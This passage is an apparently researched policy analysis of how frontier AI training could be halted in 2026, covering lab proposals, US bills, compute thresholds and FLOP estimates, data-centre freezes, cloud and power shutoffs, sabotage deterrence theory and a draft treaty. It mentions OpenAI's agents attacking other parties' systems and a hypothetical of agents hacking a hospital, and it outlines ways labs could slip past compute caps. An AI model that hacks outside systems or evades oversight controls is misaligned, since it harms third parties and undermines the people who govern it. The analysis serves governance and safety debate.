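A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it became too much smarter than people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they want limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence can become. Labs would raise these limits as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does.

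To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), where the model gave each token that actually came next a probability p_i, it is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p_i )

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower values are better. Perplexity has improved fairly smoothly, so it could give some warning that a threshold was near.

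Perplexity alone is a poor measure of danger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that it is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI calculates its own figures on internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. RL training can also make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A test of whether people could monitor OpenAI's agents would have been far more relevant in July.

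Altman and Brockman do not say where the initial limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. Until OpenAI supplies some of those details, the proposal could not make an unwilling lab stop a model. It relies on agreement among the labs, whereas Amodei wants a law.

### Objections

Critics on the right suspect that Amodei wants rules that would protect Anthropic. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that Anthropic and its associates control the organisations that would inspect the labs. Its evidence shows at most that many people in AI safety share funders and know one another, not that Anthropic controls the inspectors. But the concern about independence is legitimate, and the FRONTIER Act addresses it by requiring verifiers to disclose their funding and prove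 they are independent of the industry before they get a licence.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a better version of the argument. According to Freedom Bunker, he says that when only large labs can afford to follow the rules, those labs get to write them and keep others out. The spending thresholds in the bills reduce this problem but do not remove it. A start-up would escape most of the duties until it was very large, but as it approached a threshold it would face new costs that Anthropic and OpenAI can already bear.

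Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The June order shows why this matters. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process, and the FRONTIER Act supplies one, with written reasons and expiry dates. But its provisional orders could last more than twice as long as Anthropic's 18-day shutdown, and the developer would have almost no chance to challenge them in court in the meantime. The Kill Switch Act has fewer protections: its orders have no expiry date, and if the Secretary does not answer an appeal within five days, the developer loses the appeal. Letting a judge review a provisional order within a week or so would be a modest change, and would make the FRONTIER Act much harder to abuse.

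The most serious objection to the waiting period is that it could shrink the American lead over China. On Lifland's estimates, the wait could take as much as five months off that lead if Chinese labs did not slow down too, and Amodei puts the whole lead at a year at most. Amodei replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He relies heavily on tighter chip export controls, so the case for the wait is weaker if Congress doesn't pass those as well. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included China.

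Amodei also disagrees with the FRONTIER Act over state law. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover those subjects. California could argue that its existing duties are not "new", but the ban on enforcing such laws suggests that Congress meant to include them. In return, state attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue to enforce the federal duties. A single national standard would be cheaper for the labs, but states could no longer act when the federal government did not.

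Mowshowitz doubts that assessments and audits would restrain a lab that wants to satisfy them only on paper. He points out that Anthropic wrote one risk framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another as its own policy. This is a good reason to prefer the parts of these proposals that let someone order a stop, provided that person is willing to do it.

### The White House and the new Congress

President Trump prefers voluntary measures. On September 29 he vowed never to "stifle" AI and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump described it as morally binding, but it has no legal force, so no official can use it to stop a model.

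On October 4 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. A president cannot give the force powers that Congress has not granted, so Clayton would have to work through agencies with existing authority, such as the Commerce Department, which can send export letters. The Kill Switch Act would require the Homeland Security Secretary to consult Clayton and one other official.

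Both House bills leave the decision to stop a model to officials who work for the president. Trump opposes a general slowdown, which makes an order less likely even if Congress passes one of the bills. His administration could still issue an order, since it took Anthropic's models offline in June while generally supporting rapid development.

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so Lieu, Obernolte and the other sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation and that some senators want a special committee on AI. But most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry,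 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

A revised FRONTIER Act has the best chance of becoming law. It already has support from both parties, and it would limit state AI laws, which Trump has tried to do by executive order. Democrats now control both chambers and may demand weaker limits, which would give Trump less reason to sign. If he signed a version with the current emergency section, the Commerce Secretary could use that section almost immediately, because it does not require new regulations. Most of the bill's other duties would start at least six months to a year later.

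## Chips, data centres and electricity as a brake

A government that orders a lab to stop training needs a way to check that it has obeyed. Frontier training runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. Officials can find these buildings without the lab's help, and the companies that supply the chips or the power may be able to stop the work themselves.

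### Why compute is easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) made the first full case for controlling AI through compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Anyone with a copy of an algorithm or a finished model can easily share it, but chips are physical objects. A large cluster is hard to hide, since only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Whoever holds the chips can deny others access, if necessary by disconnecting the network or the power. An inspector can count the chips and calculate how many operations they can perform.

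Few companies supply the hardware. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Nvidia designed more than 90% of data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) at the time Sastry and colleagues were writing.

Ownership of the chips has since become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia now has stronger competition from TPUs, the chips Google designs with Broadcom. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s, double the previous quarter. TSMC makes both Nvidia's chips and TPUs, so a government that wanted to control the supply would do better to start with TSMC than with any one designer.

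The concentration of chips in big sites can be falsely reassuring, though. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that the number of chips outside those sites can grow even while their share of the total shrinks, and a ban fails if those chips are enough for one large training run. It also explains that control works much better before a model exists than afterwards, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a few GPUs can run the finished model.

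### Counting the operations in a training run

Two facts about a model are enough to estimate the compute its pretraining needed:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens the model learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, making six in all. With 1 trillion parameters and 80 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (1 × 10^12) × (8 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Many frontier models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for those models N should count only the parameters used.

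An outsider who knows the hardware can also calculate the same total from it. An H100 can theoretically perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 100,000 of them would need about 139 days for this run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that it used roughly half its compute that year for research and training. If the same share of those chips worked only on this run, they could finish it in about 16 days.

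This example is 48 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and nearly five times the 10^26 used in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. It is close to Epoch AI's largest training-run estimate as of September 2026, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. The 10^25 threshold now covers many models. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the Sanders and Casar bills would pause training above that level, which GPT-4 probably passed before its release in 2023. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) describes what one site could do in a month. At that rate, the site would pass 10^25 FLOP in less than a day.

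Public estimates of training compute are probably out of date. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and on that trend the largest run of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. No public estimate confirms a run of that size. The labs may be disclosing less, or using the compute for something other than one huge run. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap in a database, but the resulting estimate is not independent evidence of the model's capability.

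Even an exact figure for training compute would be a poor measure of capability. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's objection that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She is right, and no amount of FLOP marks the arrival of AGI. Compute is a bad way to decide which models are dangerous, but legislators still use it to decide which labs to examine because a lab can easily calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

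### How long a cap would last

Suppose Congress banned all training runs above 10^25 FLOP and every lab obeyed. A capability that now takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be out of reach by a factor of 50. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, the capability fits under the cap after t years, where

t = ln 50 / ln r

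Barnett reports that published estimates of r range from 3 to 60. The table includes two values in between and the same calculation for a cap of 10^26.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fits under 10^25 FLOP after | Fits under 10^26 FLOP after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 6 times | 2.2 years | 0.9 years |
| 16 times | 1.4 years | 0.6 years |
| 60 times | 1.0 year | 0.4 years |

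The calculation assumes that r stays constant, that improvements found on large runs also work on small ones, and that research continues under the cap. The last assumption is the least certain because labs test new methods partly at scale. A cap might therefore slow improvements, but AI systems that do research could speed them up. Barnett thinks governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

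A cap would still slow the labs considerably, even after they had regained their old position. Their training compute now grows about fivefold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, the combined effect equals a 15-fold annual increase in compute, which a cap would reduce to threefold. Assuming that capability rises with the logarithm of this combined figure, progress under the cap would run at about 40% of its former pace, or about 63% if methods improved 16-fold a year (r = 16). The cap would therefore cause a large setback followed by slower growth, and it would not stop progress permanently unless the government kept lowering it.

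*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes raising the threshold over time so that regulation affects only a few frontier systems, whereas Barnett wants to lower it. They disagree mostly about what the threshold is for. A threshold for reporting or audits can rise with the frontier, but a threshold for banning dangerous models has to fall as those models become cheaper to train. A legislature that wanted to do both would therefore need two separate thresholds.

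### What a limit on training misses

The formula above covers pretraining but not RL. SB 53 counts RL and later fine-tuning towards its threshold, so a lab cannot escape the law by moving compute from pretraining to RL. But the count is hard to check, because much of the compute in RL goes into generating the model's attempts at its tasks, which looks to an inspector much like answering customers' questions. The machines generating these attempts do not have to exchange data constantly, so a lab could also spread the work over several sites. A fairly small amount of RL can also make a model much better at one thing, such as hacking.

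A developer can also start from an existing model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one. A law could add the compute used to train the original model to the total, but officials would have to know which model the developer started from.

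*Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that all of them depend on training compute and none attaches a duty to inference, the compute spent when a model is used. A model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 operations for each token it writes. If it writes a million tokens of reasoning on a hard problem instead of a thousand, the answer uses roughly a thousand times as much compute and may be much better, but the model's training total stays the same. A lab under a training cap could use its idle training chips to run research agents in this way, and those agents might find improvements that make the banned capability achievable with less training compute than the cap allows.

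Inspectors could limit the size of clusters as well as the size of runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that an agreement can set its threshold in total operations or in operations per second. A limit on operations per second is easier to check before a run begins, since it depends only on the hardware. But a slow cluster can still reach a high total if it runs without interruption, and 1,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about nine and a half months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that methods for training across many small clusters may make it unsafe to exempt any of them. Those methods are slower and less reliable, so they are a bigger problem for a ten-year ban than for an emergency halt at a known lab.

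### The freezes on new data centres

The most extensive physical restrictions of 2026 came from people worried about electricity bills and water. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York imposed a one-year pause on state environmental permits for data centres above 50 megawatts, with exceptions for hospitals, research centres and education, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). It was the first statewide moratorium in the country. It probably had little effect on the frontier labs, because the largest data centres had not been going to New York anyway, according to AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026).

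The restrictions in Texas mattered much more. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulator and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit all the data centres waiting for a grid connection and to hold back approvals until the audit was finished. ERCOT stopped approving power for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more, and postponed its first joint study of large new users. On September 21, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centres.

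Texas resumed only its environmental permits on November 16, and by November 28 there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, although several reports that month said the state had lifted its freeze. ERCOT set December 10 as the date for its audit reports. Abbott had lost re-election by then, and his successor, Gina Hinojosa, had promised her own moratorium after she takes office in January. She does not think she can stop projects already approved, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*.

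Much less construction is at stake than the 474 gigawatts companies had requested from ERCOT, which is more than five times the Texas grid's record demand. The head of the utility regulator said that much of the requested demand would never come, and in September ERCOT excluded projects totalling about 302 gigawatts from its first study. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) also advised developers that the pause might not apply to the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region or to sites that generate all their own power.

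Voters added local restrictions on data centres on November 3. Published counts vary widely, but the best is from National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which appeared after officials had finished counting and reports that the industry lost 40 of 41 measures. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) gave an early tally of at least 33 losses on the same 41 measures. Ballotpedia's count of 46 out of 47, reported in Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026), covers all of 2026. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy's figure of 44, which is harder to reconcile with the others and probably rests on a wider definition.

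The New Republic's headline overstates what most of these places decided. At least six banned construction outright, but the most common measure, particularly in the Midwest, was a limit on electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts. Some measures last only 180 days. A 25-megawatt limit still excludes any site big enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. But state law often protects projects that already have approval, and lawyers expect existing sites to become more valuable as new ones get harder to build. OpenAI and Anthropic have already contracted for a lot of capacity, so they may lose less than a newcomer would.

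### Slower growth and shortages

All these measures act on clusters that do not exist yet. Oracle, which supplies OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, had delivered six of the eight buildings there by September 10. Epoch AI estimates that the last two began operating around November 1, during the grid pause (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*), though Oracle has not confirmed this. If the estimate is right, one of OpenAI's most important sites grew by a third during the strictest data-centre freeze in the country.

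A long and widespread freeze would eventually slow a frontier lab down. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, a freeze that delayed all new capacity by six months would leave OpenAI with half the compute it had planned to have at any given time. It could then train a smaller model, or train the planned one for twice as long. Nothing in 2026 came close to causing such a delay, because developers could build in other states or generate their own power.

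Epoch AI wrote in November that demand for chips still exceeded supply, even though Anthropic alone had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. A lab short of chips can still finish its most important training run by taking chips from customers, which slows service and loses revenue, or from research, which means running fewer experiments. In 2024, experiments took up more of OpenAI's research compute than final training runs did.

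Frontier labs could also try to get chips that others are using. OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped labs together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI. Much of the rest is under contract to other companies, but a lab that can raise tens of billions of dollars can outbid many of them.

### Who could switch off a running cluster

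OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed than their rivals because they own very little of their hardware. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, which has its own AI lab. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to companies with enormous numbers of chips, so they largely get their computing power from their owners.

A cloud provider has the technical means to end a customer's training run within minutes. Whether it may do so depends on the contract, and the big labs' contracts are mostly private. Standard cloud terms forbid customers to attack other people's systems, so a provider whose machines OpenAI's agents used in July might have had grounds to suspend them. No provider is known to have tried. Fear of what a future model might do would be a much weaker ground, and a provider that acted on it would face a lawsuit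 and lose one of its largest customers. Amazon would also damage its own investment if it cut off Anthropic. SpaceX has more to gain from a rival's delay, but it also rents capacity to Google, which would have reason to doubt its own contract if SpaceX suddenly cut off another customer.

Providers would be much more likely to act under an order. A federal court's injunction against a lab also binds anyone who knows of it and actively helps the lab break it, so a provider that kept running training the court had forbidden would risk contempt of court. The US government came closest to cutting off a lab's compute in February, when Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with Anthropic. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using. No law now in force clearly lets an official order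 a cloud provider to cut off an American lab because its model is dangerous.

The Commerce Department has more power over compute abroad than in the United States. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 16 the department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. An American lab needs no export licence for chips it trains on at home, but if it moved its training to a country where those chips require one, the department could refuse the licence or attach conditions to it.

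Once a chip maker has delivered its chips, it has less control over them than a cloud provider does. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. It now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, which may help it find smuggled chips but does not let it turn them off. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that a regulator could restrict remotely, or that would need several parties' permission before a risky training run, but a government could not quickly add such features to hardware already in use. For now, Nvidia or TSMC can withhold the next delivery, and a conflict over Taiwan might cut off deliveries to every lab at once. A lab's existing cluster would keep running and shrink slowly as parts failed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on accepting oversight, which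 would influence the next training run but not the current one.

The electricity supplier can shut down a cluster if the site has no generators of its own. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires large new users to accept being cut off in a grid emergency, such as a winter storm, though the duty may not extend to buildings that connected before the law applied. Utilities generally have to serve their customers on equal terms, so a utility would need an order from a regulator or a court to disconnect a lab because of its research. Abbott held up new connections but left existing ones alone, and never claimed the power to cut them off. Even a disconnection might do the lab little harm. Labs save copies of a model at intervals during training, and if they could still reach the latest copy, they could resume from it when the power returned or on another company's chips.

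## Stops forced by other countries

A foreign government cannot order a lab in California to stop training, but it could sabotage the lab's data centres, start a war that cuts off its chip supply, or sign a treaty with the United States that requires both countries to stop training. None of this had happened to a frontier lab by early December 2026, so the case for each relies on argument and analogy.

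### Sabotage as deterrence

The best-known argument that rival countries would stop a lab by force is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their theory mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that a nuclear power will not attack another because the victim would strike back and destroy it.

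Hendrycks and colleagues assume that a state in control of superintelligence could build weapons that even a nuclear power could not resist. If the state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. A rival would suffer either way, so it has a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. It also has the means, because frontier training needs huge data centres that are hard to hide and fairly easy to damage. If each side knows this about the other, neither should try to race ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

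Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to escalate in steps. A state would begin with espionage, to find out what to attack. It might then use an insider to tamper with training data, or have hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. If that failed, it could launch an overt cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply. The next step would be missile strikes on data centres, though the researchers doubt these would be needed. After that, the state could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

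Under the theory, a rival would act before a superintelligence project nears completion, because afterwards it would be too late. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, criticises the theory. An unsigned comment under the article, apparently by one of the theory's authors, proposes a more precise red line at fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems. It predicts that this stage would last for months and that rivals could detect it. A lab could therefore get a long way before anyone attacked it. OpenAI's agents had not reached that point in October, when they still failed at most of the longer research tasks.

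### Whether the threat would work

A rival can act in time only if it knows how close the lab is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that counting chips and data centres is not enough to judge this, because a new algorithm can matter just as much. DeepSeek showed this in January 2025 with R1, a model that needed much less hardware than its American competitors and surprised senior US officials. A government that relies on the wrong signs may miss a breakthrough or attack a data centre that only serves ordinary customers. The fear of missing a breakthrough also makes a mistaken attack more likely. A state that expects to be attacked once it seems close to superintelligence may attack first.

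Fully automated research should be easier to detect than a new algorithm, since it would occupy a large share of a lab's chips and many employees would know about it. But automation is arriving gradually, and people inside the labs have trouble measuring it. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would have to produce a more precise estimate in secret before its government risked a war.

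The gradual change also makes it hard to agree on a red line. Wildeford and Delaney point out that everyone can recognise a nuclear launch, whereas a lab could approach superintelligence in steps that each look too small to justify an attack. A commenter on their article replies that states can announce red lines and adjust them through talks. They could, but a lab could get around a ban on fully automated research by having a few people approve its agents' plans each morning.

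Even a successful attack might not delay the lab for long. Wildeford and Delaney note that a company can rebuild a data centre or move a training run to another one. OpenAI's computing power has been quadrupling every year. If an attack destroyed a quarter of it, the company would be back to its old level in about two months, provided that new hardware kept arriving on schedule and there was somewhere to install it. Recovering from the loss of half would take about three and a half months, so only repeated attacks could hold a lab back for years.

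Covert sabotage might delay a lab for longer than the physical damage alone would. A lab that found signs of tampering in one training run would have to check all the others, and it could no longer trust the models it had already trained. OpenAI paused in September after the discovery of a single gap in its network, and an intrusion by hackers working for a foreign state would be a much stronger reason to stop.

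The threat also has to be believable, and carrying it out could be disastrous for the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, especially if they were unsure how powerful the American model would be. They might also be able to steal the model, which would remove much of their reason to destroy it.

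Better security at the labs could make deterrence between countries more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes. Anthropic has good reasons to protect its weights from theft, and it delayed a training run partly to do so, but each such security improvement also removes one of the milder ways a rival could interfere.

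*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the theory that the threat of sabotage deters states from racing to dominate AI. But it says states need the right stabilising measures to turn the impulse to sabotage into deterrence, which is a more modest claim than saying deterrence already exists. MAIM is weak as a prediction because, before attacking, a government would have to be confident about the danger, the timing and the other side's response all at once. It is more useful as a warning that a panicking government might attack without that confidence.

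### If Taiwan's chips stopped coming

If China blockaded Taiwan, TSMC's chip factories there might have to close even if nobody attacked them, because the island imports nearly all its fuel and stores only enough natural gas for a couple of weeks. A war could destroy the factories or scatter the engineers who run them.

A lab's existing clusters would shrink only slowly. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, it recorded roughly 220 failures of chips or their memory in 54 days. At that rate, a cluster would lose about 9% of its chips in a year if the lab could not repair any. A lab could therefore finish a training run already under way, and probably start another of the same size.

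The next generation of models would be set back more, because a lab that had planned to quadruple its compute in a year would have to manage with what it had. It could buy chips from other companies, but even if OpenAI had bought all the AI compute others were using at the end of 2025, it would have gained only about a year and a half of growth at its usual pace.

How long the shortage lasted would depend on whether the factories survived. After a short blockade, TSMC could resume production once it had fuel and materials again. The Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that if the factories were lost for good, the rest of the world would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace them. TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that three years is optimistic. Even with full support from Taiwan, its first plant there took from 2021 to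 late 2024 to go from the start of construction to volume production. In October 2025 the plant produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

These estimates concern factories. A lab's own delay would be shorter because its researchers would keep improving their methods. The lab might progress at about 40% to 63% of its normal pace, as it might under a cap on training compute. A one-year cut in chip supply would then leave it four to seven months behind, and a three-year cut 13 to 21 months behind. The shortage would probably also slow research into new methods, which would lengthen the delay. The lab could shorten the delay by taking chips away from its customers.

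A Taiwan crisis would therefore slow the labs without forcing any of them to stop training. It could delay them for longer than an attack on a single data centre, but China would be very unlikely to start a war over Taiwan just to delay them. Chinese labs also use chips that depend on TSMC, though they can buy some from Chinese manufacturers.

### A treaty that bans frontier training

A treaty could stop training without an attack. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty with the United States and China as its leading members. They estimate that if the United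 States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
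| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

The limit on new models is a tenth of the EU's threshold and about 1/500 of the largest training run Epoch AI has estimated, so the agreement would stop frontier pretraining at every lab at once. Companies could still run their existing models for customers, and the agreement's technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

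The monitoring would rely on counting chips. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to move its larger clusters into declared facilities and register them. Countries would then have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Smaller clusters could stay outside the declared facilities because they are too slow to matter. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

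That margin would shrink as methods improved. Scher and colleagues point out that as a given capability came to need less compute, inspectors would have to monitor proportionally smaller clusters. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, the rate they cite, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to a single chip in about two and a half years. They therefore also want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They think this is feasible because only about 5,000 researchers work at the top companies, and perhaps a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development. The treaty body could interview these people, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

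A ban on research is the hardest part to verify, since a few people with ordinary computers can develop a new idea. They need chips to test it, which helps inspectors somewhat. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also considers that AI is likely to automate research. Once agents did most of the work, inspectors would learn much less from interviews and would have to examine what the monitored chips were running instead.

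Another weakness of inspections is that the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. If the United States suspected a secret cluster in China, it could request a challenge inspection, and China would have to open the site within 24 hours of the treaty's Executive Council approving it. But the council would initially consist of only these two countries, and it could approve an inspection only by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues use as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. That rule would not work with only two council members, but they could agree that neither may veto an inspection on its own territory. MIRI's draft partly compensates for the veto by letting both countries use satellites and spies and by protecting whistleblowers. A veto would also look suspicious.

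The treaty would pressure countries that refused to join. Only members could own large numbers of AI chips or the equipment to make them, and members would enforce this with export controls and sanctions. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could take stronger measures to disrupt the project. The treaty resembles MAIM here because both end in sabotage, but treaty members would have agreed in advance on what was forbidden and would have a procedure for settling disputes first. Taiwan could be covered without becoming a member, much as it accepts nuclear inspections today without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

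Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would ban, so each side would continue in secret unless someone could check. MIRI's draft treaty includes ways to check, but it does not reduce military demand for those capabilities. Another objection is that the treaty would give governments dangerous powers to monitor researchers and computers. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers, but argue that leaving superintelligence to a handful of people would concentrate power far more. That reply works only if superintelligence is near, because if it is decades away, the treaty imposes most of its burdens for little benefit.

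It is also uncertain how long such a treaty could last. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could continue for decades. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers and finds that it becomes harder to sustain as compute grows, because a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In one example, both countries have reason to cooperate for almost 19 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends that to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32. These numbers depend on the example's assumptions and are not a forecast. Under MIRI's proposal, new chips would be tracked as well as old ones, so that growth in compute should not help a country that cheats. But existing chips would stay in place, and a country that openly abandoned the treaty could quickly start a large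 training run.

### The US-China dialogue

President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced a much smaller agreement. The US and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. The next exchange was due in November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House had not said when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share.

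In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China were establishing the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". In the remarks Sputnik reported, he did not say whether the November exchange had taken place.

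The channel will need domestic reporting rules to be of much use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks a likely case is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports, and reports under California's law go to a state office. The federal government might therefore learn of an incident too late to warn China, or not at all.

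Nothing the two governments have announced could stop a training run. If an American lab's AI agents hacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing could use the channel to complain, and the White House could ask the lab to pause. The lab might well agree, but US officials would have no clearer power to order a pause than they had before the summit. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can manage for now.

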